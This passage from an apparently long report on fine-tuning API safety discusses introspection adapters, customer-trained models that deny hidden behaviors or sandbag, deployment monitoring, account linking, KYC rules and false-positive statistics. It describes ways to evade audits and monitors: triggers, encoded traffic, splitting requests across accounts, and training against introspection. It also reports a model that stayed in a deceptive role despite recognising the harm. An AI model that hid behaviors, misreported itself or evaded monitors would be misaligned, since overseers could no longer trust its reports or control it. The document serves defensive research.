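Most of this research uses deliberately planted behaviors. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can report accidental changes. They collected 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that people had published online, often for purposes unrelated to safety. These fine-tunes are much closer to real customer jobs than models with planted behaviors are.

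The team tested each model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories and had another model score the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. They measured the change in each category as the fine-tuned model's average score minus the base model's. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, become riskier or stayed largely unchanged. Unlike Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, these could learn that "largely unchanged" is sometimes the right answer.

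They also redesigned the adapter. A standard introspection adapter works from the input to each layer of the model. The new version works separately from the base model's output h and the fine-tuning's contribution Δh:

h′ = h + B[A₁h; A₂Δh]

Training adjusts the matrices A₁, A₂ and B. The formula omits a step that rescales h and Δh. A provider that fine-tunes with LoRA already computes Δh separately, so this design adds little work.

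The table gives the share of correct answers (safer, unchanged or riskier) for models that the adapters had not seen in training:

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
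| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Redesigned adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Asking the models directly gave the right answer less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. The redesigned adapter did best in every column, but it beat always giving the most common answer by only 1 to 8 percentage points. On a measure that gives rare answers equal weight, it beat the standard adapter in only half of the comparisons. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show a clear practical advantage over a probe.

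A provider can also measure these changes by sending the harmful requests to both models, which is how the team got the correct answers. This takes more computation but is far more accurate. The adapters may be more useful for explaining a change, since their written reports were better than the unaided models' reports in every comparison.

### Can a customer train a model to give false reports?

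AuditBench showed that a customer can train a model to deny a behavior when asked about it directly. Introspection adapters, tested by Shenoy and colleagues, still produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. Two models that had never confessed under questioning did so in 22% and 26% of their answers with an adapter.

This suggests that training against confession mostly changes a model's answers and leaves the information inside it. Experiments with much smaller adapters support that interpretation. On Qwen3-14B, a minimal LoRA adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. An adapter that small probably can't add much knowledge to a model, so it must be using something the model already represents.

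However, nobody had trained the AuditBench models to resist an introspection adapter. A determined customer might do that, especially on an open-weight model. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so a customer could test a Llama 3.3 70B fine-tune against one before uploading the data to a host. Providers should train their own adapters and keep them private, although a model that evades one adapter may evade a similar one.

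Follow-up questions may expose a false report, but the evidence is limited. In one experiment, a researcher trained Llama 3 8B to keep writing insecure code while describing itself as safe. GPT-4o then rated how evasive the model's answers about itself were on a 100-point scale. Its first answers scored 17.5, slightly below the 20.1 of a benign control. As the questions challenged its earlier answers, its score rose to 38.1 by the fifth question, higher than any other model's in the experiment. This result comes from one small model and only four starting questions, and the model already wrote insecure code before fine-tuning. In an earlier attempt, training the model to give safe descriptions of itself had accidentally removed the misalignment.

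A customer could also hide one harmful behavior among many harmless ones. One of the UK sandbaggers had distracting habits, and with the adapter it often reported those alongside or instead of its hidden abilities. If a provider reads only the top five guesses, a model with enough quirks could fill the list with accurate reports of harmless ones. The provider could ask specifically about harmful behavior, since the distracting habits came up most often when the questions were about quirks in general.

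Teaching a model to give false reports may also leave evidence in the training file. A company might reasonably train its assistant to state its name and maker. It has much less reason to include many examples in which the assistant denies having hidden goals or triggers. An auditor that finds such examples should test for the behaviors the assistant denies.

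## What can monitoring catch once the model is in use?

A customer who hides a harmful behavior behind a trigger has to send the trigger to use that behavior. On a hosted service, this gives the provider another chance to catch the behavior, without having to guess the trigger. If the reply is harmful in plain text, an ordinary classifier can flag it, even if the model passed every test before deployment.

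### From a flagged reply to a suspension

Microsoft publishes the fullest description of this kind of monitoring. Classifiers check prompts and replies for harmful content and rate its severity. The system then scores each customer's pattern of use based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether it seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to get around a model's safeguards, raise the score.

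An AI model reviews a sample of the flagged text, and Microsoft employees may review it when the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable. Once the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe, repeated or unaddressed abuse can lead to suspension.

Customers with confidential data can opt out of human review with Microsoft's approval, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. Automated review can continue, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask them to turn human review back on.

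OpenAI says that an organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. OpenAI can also hold back a reply while it runs more checks. Customers can attach a *safety identifier*, a stable code for each of their own users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organization. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them.

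Monitoring on Amazon Bedrock depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic from most OpenAI models, and all traffic from Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days for automated analysis. AWS lists no model from either group for supervised fine-tuning. For other Bedrock models, AWS says only that it "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms." If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the account holder for information and may suspend a customer who doesn't respond.

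### How much of this is adapted to fine-tuned models?

Monitoring can catch very little once the model is in use, judging by the documentation. Microsoft runs the same real-time filters on base models and fine-tuned ones. AWS has a separate page for Nova Forge, its program for building customized versions of its Nova models. That page, *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, describes classifiers on inputs and outputs, a search for recurring behavior, and possible suspension, with no human review. Both companies apply general methods to customized models, and neither describes comparing a model's traffic with its training data.

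When OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for GPT-4o in 2024, it said it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored their use. Its current guide describes only the test that follows a completed fine-tuning job. Research offers little guidance on monitoring deployed fine-tunes, which Egler and colleagues left to future work.

A general monitoring system can also lose one of its signals when a model has been fine-tuned. Microsoft counts repeated jailbreak attempts as evidence of intent, but a customer whose fine-tuned model has stopped refusing doesn't need to attempt any. But a fine-tuning provider could gather evidence that an ordinary monitor lacks by also sending each flagged request to the base model. If the base model refuses and the fine-tuned model complies, the fine-tuning is the likely cause, and the provider should review the whole fine-tuning job again.

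### What many requests reveal

A weak classifier becomes much more useful when a provider counts its flags over time. Suppose that it flags 2% of an abusive customer's replies and 0.1% of an honest customer's, and that each flag is independent. After 500 requests, the chances are:

| Account | At least one flag | At least four flags |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | More than 99.9% | 99% |
| Honest | 39% | 0.2% |

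Acting on a single flag would disrupt two in five honest customers, while waiting for four flags would catch nearly every abusive account and disrupt very few honest ones. But real flags aren't independent. A crime novelist's account might collect dozens for the same harmless reason, so someone still has to review the text.

Counting flagged requests doesn't help if no single request deserves a flag. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on this problem in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using simulated conversations between a user and an AI agent. In 582 of them, the user split a harmful goal into 3 to 13 requests that each looked innocent. Monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful from benign conversations well, with an AUROC of 0.95.

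The monitors were much worse at raising the alarm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal, a window with a median length of 10 messages. Every monitor they tested did poorly by this measure on the split requests. Such a monitor could help a provider choose which accounts to investigate, but it might interrupt innocent work or act too late to prevent harm.

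A provider would probably do better to store a running assessment of each account than to give a monitor a longer transcript. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a covert task across several code changes. Monitors that only received more history missed it, and the only one that caught it tracked suspicion as it built up.

### Linking accounts

The abusive customer in the example above could spread the 500 requests across 100 accounts. Each account would then send only five, and almost none would reach four flags. The provider would have to discover that the accounts belong to the same customer.

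Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they used to train their own models. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and looked harmless on its own. The campaign became visible when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic connected the accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods, synchronized timing and other details of the requests. By September, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it was tracing networks of such accounts to the organization behind them instead of banning each account separately.

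Some links between a provider's accounts and a wider operation are visible only outside the provider's service. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), investigators connected ChatGPT accounts to a wider network partly by watching how accounts on X reposted one another. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. A provider that relied only on its own classifiers might have missed both connections.

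Bans often don't last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

These cases involved ordinary models, and fine-tuning would make both tactics harder. A Microsoft customer's fine-tuned model is available only to that customer, so an attacker who spread traffic across 100 accounts would have to train 100 copies. A banned customer would also have to upload the data and train the model again. A provider could compare each new training file with files from banned accounts, though a careful attacker would rewrite the data first. None of these companies documents doing this comparison.

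### What monitoring misses

Classifiers that expect plain text fail on encoded traffic, so a provider would need another method, such as running the activation probe from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* on every request to a fine-tuned model. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* shows that screening replies one at a time has the same limits as screening training samples one at a time. When only the customer knows what a choice of wording means, the provider may find nothing even if it reads all the replies together.

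Harm to people who use a customer's product is also difficult to see, because each exchange can look ordinary on its own. Anthropic found a studio running more than 20 dating apps that promised human matches but used Claude to play many of them. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio's 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary roleplay app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its replies might therefore catch some cases like this.

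A fine-tuned model can also harm people without anyone misusing it. If an honest customer's model writes insecure code or gives bad financial advice, its users may not notice, and a classifier for violence or hate won't flag it. To find the problem, the provider would need to check the quality of the answers or hear from someone who was harmed.

If an outsider has poisoned an honest customer's data and sends the trigger through the customer's product, monitoring by account would implicate the customer instead of the attacker. Identifiers for individual users help, because the harmful replies would cluster around one person. Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a 2024 tool that gives customers information about users with a pattern of abuse, if the customer sends user information with each request. A malicious customer could invent a new identifier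 for every request, so the provider should still count harmful replies for the account as a whole.

### Connecting the tests with the monitoring

When an audit is worrying but inconclusive, a provider has options between approving the model and rejecting it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* proposes two thresholds for its probe, with datasets rejected if they score above the higher one and sent for review if they score between the two. A provider could also release the model with a cap on daily requests and have a capable monitoring model read every reply.

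The cap limits the damage if the suspicion turns out to be right. Suppose that every request is harmful, that the monitor flags a share d of the replies, and that the provider suspends the model T days after the first flag. With a cap of C requests per day, the expected number of harmful replies is at most about

N = 1/d + C·T

With d = 2% and T = 2 days, a cap of 200 requests a day gives 450 harmful replies, and a cap of 10,000 gives 20,050. Making the monitor ten times as sensitive would reduce each figure by only 45. A lower cap or a faster response would help much more, at least when the customer uses the model heavily.

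However, a patient customer could behave well until the provider lifts the cap. A trial period without incident is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no trigger, and the provider should be ready to test the model again if its use changes. The provider can tell roughly from the training file what traffic to expect. If a model trained on legal contracts starts receiving chemistry questions or unreadable text, an auditing agent could use those prompts as hints when searching for a trigger.

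The closest documented practice is in Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service. According to AWS, it learns how each account normally uses AI models and reports departures from that pattern. These reports are meant to catch stolen credentials and have low severity by default. Low severity seems sensible for fine-tuned models too, because honest businesses also change what they do. When a customer's use of a model changes, the provider should test the model again before suspending access.

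| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filtering the prompts and replies of fine-tuned models | Documented by Microsoft |
| Limiting or suspending an account after signs of abuse | Documented by Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI |
| Delaying replies or blocking one end user | Documented by OpenAI, for GPT-5 |
| Reporting unusual model use | Documented by AWS, for stolen credentials |
| Retesting fine-tuned models while they are in use | Stated by OpenAI in 2024; not in its current guide |
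| Separate thresholds for rejection and review | Proposed by researchers |
| Releasing an uncertain model with a cap and closer monitoring | A proposal; no provider here documents it |
| Retesting when traffic departs from the stated purpose | A proposal; no provider here documents it |

### When customers can download the weights

This monitoring depends on the model staying on the provider's machines, and Tinker's customers can take their models elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* documents a function that exports trained weights "for use outside Tinker" and supplies download links. Customers can merge the weights into a standalone model, or keep them as a LoRA adapter and run it on top of the base model with their own software. They can also share a checkpoint with other Tinker users or upload it to Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. The upload command creates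 a private repository unless the customer asks for a public one, according to Thinking Machines Lab.

Once a customer downloads a model's weights, the provider can no longer monitor how the model is used or suspend access to it. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a fine-tuner has no control over separate moderation classifiers, rate limits and account suspension unless they also control the platform that runs the model. A customer who downloads the weights gains that control. Thinking Machines Lab's usage policy covers downloading as well as hosted use, but the company would have to learn of a violation from someone else.

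A provider could therefore decide on export separately from deployment. It could let a customer use a model it is unsure about under monitoring, and withhold the download until a full audit is complete. It could also keep a copy of each exported adapter to help identify the source if a harmful model appeared in public.

These measures would do less against a determined attacker, who can train the same open-weight model privately. OpenAI reports that one Chinese strategy for covert online operations already emphasizes locally run open-weight models. Checks before export are more useful to an honest customer with poisoned data, because the provider's monitoring can't warn them after the model leaves the service.

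## Should providers verify who their customers are?

Suspending an abusive account achieves little if the customer can open another one the next day. Banks have a similar problem with money launderers, and US law requires them to run *know-your-customer* (KYC) checks, in which they verify customers' identities and assess their risk. A fine-tuning provider could use such checks to stop banned customers from opening new accounts and to limit how often one person can try to get a harmful dataset accepted. The provider would still have to test the model, because knowing who a customer is reveals little about what is in their training file.

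### What banks check

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) summarizes the duties of US banks. A bank must identify each customer and verify the details. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its *beneficial owners*, which a US Treasury rule defines as anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. The bank then assesses the customer's risk, looks more closely at risky customers, monitors their accounts, and reports suspicious activity to the government.

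Most of these steps have a counterpart in fine-tuning:

| Step | What it would mean for a fine-tuning account |
|---|---|
| Identify | Record the organization's legal name and the person who creates the job |
| Verify | Check company registers and an ID, and confirm that the person may act for the organization |
| Find the real owner | Ask who controls the organization, and whether it is training the model for somebody else |
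| Rate the risk | Consider the stated purpose, the source of the data, and whether the customer wants to download the weights |
| Keep watching | Compare each new training file, and the model's traffic, with the stated purpose |

A fine-tuning provider can check a customer's stated purpose better than many businesses can, because it has the training file. If a customer says the model will summarize contracts and then uploads scrambled text, the provider has a good reason to ask questions before training starts. Egan and Heim point out that a company renting out computing power can ask customers about their plans but may have no way to verify the answers, because it often can't see their data.

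When US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their transactions to stay below the limit. If a fine-tuning provider asked for identification only above a certain level of spending, that threshold would be even easier to avoid, because Qi and colleagues' cheapest attack cost less than $0.20. A provider that wants identification therefore has to ask for it before the first job, however small.

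### Proposals and laws

Egan and Heim proposed that the US require companies that rent out computing power for AI to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The checks would apply only to customers who used about as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. By comparison, the fine-tuning jobs in Egler and colleagues' study cost $120 on average. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss malicious uses that need little computing power, and they leave those to other safeguards.

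In January 2024 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule for providers of *infrastructure as a service*, meaning rented processors, storage and networks. The rule would have required these companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report on large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for the draft, compared the identity checks to know-your-customer (KYC) requirements in other industries.

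The Commerce Department's draft rule imposed no immediate duties, and the department doesn't appear to have issued a final version. An earlier attempt in 2021 also produced no rule, according to Mayer Brown (2024). In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the draft. Even if it had taken effect, the rule might not have covered services where customers only upload examples, since those customers don't rent the infrastructure themselves. It dealt with customers' identities and large training runs, so a provider could have complied without testing any fine-tuned models.

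California's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025) and New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) don't require developers to identify fine-tuning customers or screen their models. Both laws regulate companies that develop *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. SB 53 is already in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

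These laws could still affect fine-tuning indirectly. If a large developer's framework promises to screen customers' fine-tuned models, breaking that promise could cost the developer up to $1 million for a first violation in New York and up to $3 million for each later one. The developer can avoid this risk by not making the promise. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a company that only hosts other developers' models isn't a frontier developer under the New York law, so a provider hosting open-weight models may have no duties under it.

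An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to prevent others from misusing their models. SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for such misuse, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might examine fine-tuning if the developer's safety commitments cover it.

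### When a customer becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and a customer who fine-tunes such a model can in principle become a provider too. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, this happens only if the fine-tuning uses more than one third of the computing that went into training the original model. A common estimate of training compute is

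C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning usually leaves N the same, so a customer would need about a third as many tokens as the original training used. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the customer would need 5 trillion. The largest file Microsoft accepts, 512 MB, holds very roughly 130 million tokens, so the customer would have to train on it nearly 40,000 times.

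According to Freshfields, a customer who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with *systemic risk*, a category meant for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for others. Reaching even the lower threshold with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 80 billion tokens, or around 600 passes over the same file.

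A customer who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification and its training data. The Commission lists no duty to identify fine-tuning customers or screen their models. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks from the use of those models. That use could reasonably include fine-tuning, but each provider would have to draw that conclusion for itself. The guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

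| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Must anyone identify fine-tuning customers? | Must anyone screen their models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Proposal | Only above a threshold far beyond ordinary fine-tuning | No |
| US Commerce Department's draft | Apparently never finalized | Possibly foreign customers of cloud companies | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
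| New York's RAISE Act | In effect from January 1, 2027 | No | No |
| EU AI Act guidelines | In use, not binding | No | No specific duty |

### Identification at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced organization verification in April 2025, according to Business Standard. The company said it wanted to reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to developers. Someone at the organization had to supply a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days.

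OpenAI required verification for fine-tuning for a time, but only for one training method. In May 2025, it opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to verified organizations (*Fine-tuning updates*). Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, announced at the same time, was available to every paying customer, according to Chris McKay's report for Maginative. Researchers have demonstrated most of the known attacks with supervised fine-tuning, so a malicious customer could apparently have copied them without showing an ID. OpenAI seems to have required verification only for its most advanced models and features, whether or not they were the easiest to misuse.

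Greenblatt (2025) reported in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* that to verify an OpenAI account, someone on it had to upload pictures of their ID and face, and that OpenAI accepted the verification immediately. A check like this links an account to an ID and a face, but it doesn't establish whom the person works for or what they plan to do.

By October 2026, OpenAI's verification process had become more like a bank's. *API Organization Verification* describes separate checks of a business and of a person, and some products require both. The business may have to provide a registration or tax number, describe its activities, and show that the applicant is authorized to apply on its behalf. OpenAI may compare this information with official records and screen the business for risk. Each person can verify only one account or organization.

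OpenAI's gradual closure of self-serve fine-tuning probably now keeps out throwaway accounts better than an ID check. New organizations can no longer create fine-tuning jobs, so someone who opens a new account with a false identity can't fine-tune anything. However, the closure also makes established accounts more valuable to thieves.

### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI requires more verification from customers who want its models to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Its *trusted access* program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Trusted access is now part of Daybreak, a suite of cybersecurity products. Individuals can apply for its Blue tier, but the Red tier, which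 reduces refusals on more of the latest models, is generally open only to approved organizations.

OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. An approved organization must then turn on reduced refusals for particular users or projects before they take effect. It may not resell its access or use it in products for its own customers. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires separate approval, and customers can call it through the API only from an approved internet address.

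An arrangement like OpenAI's Daybreak would suit some fine-tuning customers, though OpenAI doesn't describe Daybreak as a route to fine-tuning. A company that builds a moderation tool needs offensive training examples, which an ordinary filter may reject. A provider could approve that company to upload such data for one named project, while still rejecting the same file from customers it hasn't approved. The finished model would still need testing, because the approval covers the data and not what the model learns from it.

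### What a verified identity adds

The clearest benefit of verification is that a provider can count attempts by person instead of by account. The attacker in the earlier example, whose datasets each have a 5% chance of passing a filter, has a 92% chance of getting at least one through in 50 attempts. If the provider stops accepting files from a customer after five rejections, that chance falls to 23%, and the attacker needs ten identities to make all 50 attempts. Without verification, the attacker may need only ten email addresses.

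Verification probably also deters people who would misuse a model only if they could do so anonymously. It makes a ban harder to evade, because a banned customer needs another person's documents as well as another account. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for fine-tuning, and both are presumably weaker against an organized group that can recruit people or buy documents.

A provider might also want to test verified customers less often, but this would make a verified account more useful to an attacker. Suppose that an audit catches 56% of harmful models, roughly the rate of Egler and colleagues' agent with all its tools. If the provider audits every job, 44% of harmful models get through. If it audits only one in ten jobs from verified customers, about 94% of harmful models from those customers get through, which more than doubles an attacker's chance of success.

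Attackers look for accounts that get easier treatment. After Anthropic discovered mass fraud on its service in early 2026, it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, which it described as "the pathways most commonly exploited." A basic audit costs about $1, so a provider could afford to test most verified customers' models too, and treat these customers differently in how it responds to the results. For instance, it could call a known business to discuss a worrying result before blocking the model.

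### False accounts, resellers and stolen accounts

The same fraud shows that an account's stated owner may reveal little about who uses it. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three Chinese companies responsible, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, got it through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The resellers also used other companies' cloud platforms, so a strict check by Anthropic alone would have left those routes open.

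Anthropic eventually traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and linked others to senior staff at Moonshot. Registration hadn't revealed who was behind the accounts, so Anthropic relied on data about their requests, including details that matched public profiles of Moonshot's staff.

These accounts used ordinary models. A reseller would have more trouble hiding a fine-tuning client, because it would have to upload the client's training file, and the provider could see that one account was training models for many unrelated purposes. Honest consultants also train models for many purposes, so the provider could ask such customers to name the client for each job, much as a bank tries to identify an account's real owner.

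Shell companies, which exist only on paper, are harder to deal with. Egan and Heim note that they have caused enforcement problems even for the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, which was due to have funding for 350 staff in 2024, far more than most fine-tuning providers could assign to such work. Providers could share information about suspicious customers, as Anthropic says it does with other AI companies and cloud providers, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors.

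A thief who takes over a genuine account doesn't need false documents. Dividing authority within the customer's organization can help. For example, Microsoft Foundry lets only owners deploy a model, so a thief with one stolen password may not be able to deploy one. A provider could also ask for a new identity check when someone who has never trained a model uploads a large file.

### Who would be shut out

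Verification also stops some honest customers. OpenAI accepts only original, physical IDs from supported countries, and it doesn't manually override a failed result or explain the decision further. Customers who fail keep the access they already had, but that doesn't help a new business that needs a restricted feature.

Rules meant to stop fraud can also exclude ordinary small businesses. In the forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, one customer couldn't verify their business, whose account was older than ChatGPT, after using their ID to verify a personal account. The advice was to try a different ID or wait 90 days. OpenAI's newer limit of one account or organization per person could be harder on people who run a business alone, because they have no colleague to verify it instead. Another customer, replying to OpenAI's announcement of reinforcement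 fine-tuning, refused to provide a government ID because the risk was "a smidge too high." OpenAI hasn't published how many customers fail verification or choose not to try.

Some of these people will fine-tune an open-weight model elsewhere. If the new host doesn't test models, an honest customer whose training accidentally weakened a model's refusals may never find out. A provider could reduce this problem by asking for less proof of identity when a customer only wants to use a small model on the provider's own machines, and more when they want a highly capable model or a download of the weights.

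### Harm that an identity check can't reveal

An identity check doesn't help when an honest customer uploads poisoned data, and the customer's good reputation might persuade the provider to look less closely. It also doesn't help with accidental harm, because a customer could describe a project honestly and neither side would see the danger.

The provider's questions will be more useful if it also asks where the training data came from. It should search for triggers in examples that a company bought from a supplier or collected from public web pages, even if it has no reason to suspect the company. If it finds any, it will also have the name of a real person to warn.

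## How many honest customers would be stopped?

A check with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest fine-tuning jobs, and OpenAI's customers have trained hundreds of thousands of models. If harmful jobs are rare, the false flags can easily outnumber the correct ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Let π be the share of jobs that are harmful, t the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of flagged jobs that really are harmful is

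πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The term πt counts harmful jobs that the check flags, and (1 − π)f counts honest ones. With all its tools, Egler and colleagues' auditing agent had t = 56.2% and f = 1%. For 10,000 jobs, those rates give:

| Harmful jobs | Harmful jobs caught | Honest jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 99 | 36% |
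| 1,000 | 562 | 90 | 86% |

If 10 jobs were harmful, a provider that blocked every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each harmful job it stopped, and would still miss four of the 10 harmful jobs.

Overlooking this effect is called the *base-rate fallacy*. Stefan Axelsson warned about it in a 2000 paper on detecting computer intrusions, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that it is still unclear in the field how low a false alarm rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats Axelsson's example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false positive rate. Even if the test never misses a case, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The researchers had the same problem when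 their search for malicious computer commands produced far more false positives than they had expected.

Even a more accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers screening 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, with a lie detector that has an accuracy index of 0.90. That is better than the agent's AUROC of 0.811, yet between 95% and 99.5% of the employees who failed would be innocent. The council found that the rarity of spies affected the ratio of false to true alarms far more than the test's accuracy or threshold did.

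If 10 in 10,000 jobs are harmful, the agent's false positive rate would have to fall to 0.056%, or about one honest job in 1,800, for half of its flags to be right.

No provider publishes π, and providers may not know it themselves. They can't easily work it out from the number of flags. The agent would flag 1.06% of all jobs if 10 in 10,000 were harmful and 1.00% if none were, so a small error in the estimate of f would hide the difference. Thoroughly investigating a random sample doesn't help much either, because a sample of 500 jobs would miss all 10 harmful ones about 61% of the time.

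### How certain is the 1%?

The 1% figure comes from one flagged audit out of 100. If those audits were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. With 10 harmful jobs in 10,000, the provider would wrongly flag 3 honest jobs at the lower end, and about 65% of all flags would be correct. At the upper end, it would wrongly flag about 540 honest jobs, and about 1% of all flags would be correct.

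The audits weren't independent, because Egler and colleagues audited each of five benign models 20 times. If something about a model makes the auditor suspicious once, it will probably do so again. A common correction for repeated measurements gives the number of independent audits that would be equally informative:

n′ = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of audits, m is the number per model, and ρ measures from 0 to 1 how similar the results for one model tend to be. With n = 100, m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the 100 audits give about as much information as 21 independent ones. If every audit of a model gave the same result, the 100 audits would give only as much information as five. A check that flagged none of five benign models could still have a false positive rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

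The rate also depends on which models are tested. All five were trained on public datasets, and the team included some because they were difficult. The model trained on proteins and diseases received high scores because the auditor judged that its data contained false medical information. A real provider's rate might therefore be below 1% for customer service models and much higher for medical ones.

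The team also chose the threshold using the same audits it used to measure the error rate, which makes a check look better than it is. For example, if 100 independent benign audits all have different scores, a threshold just above the second-highest score flags one of them, so the measured false positive rate is 1%. A new benign model's score is equally likely to fall in any of 101 places in the ranking, and it is flagged if it lands in the top two. The expected false positive rate for new models is therefore about 2%. The agent gives whole-number scores with many ties, so the effect in this study was probably smaller.

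*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured the same kind of bias in medicine, using simulated studies of different sizes drawn from data on 44,503 people. Studies that chose their cutoff and measured accuracy on the same sample tended to overstate the detection rate, especially when the sample was small. In earlier work on another questionnaire, the average overstatement was 7 percentage points with 100 participants and 1 point with 1,000. The false positive rate was off by no more than about a point on average. An error of that size hardly matters for a depression questionnaire, but it could double a false positive rate from 1% to 2%.

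A provider could avoid this bias by choosing the threshold on one set of benign jobs and measuring the false alarm rate on another. It would learn more from auditing many customers' models once each than from auditing a few repeatedly. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.056%, it would need to audit about 5,300 benign jobs without a false alarm. A large provider has handled that many jobs, but it would have to be fairly sure that they were benign.

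### When an honest model really is less safe

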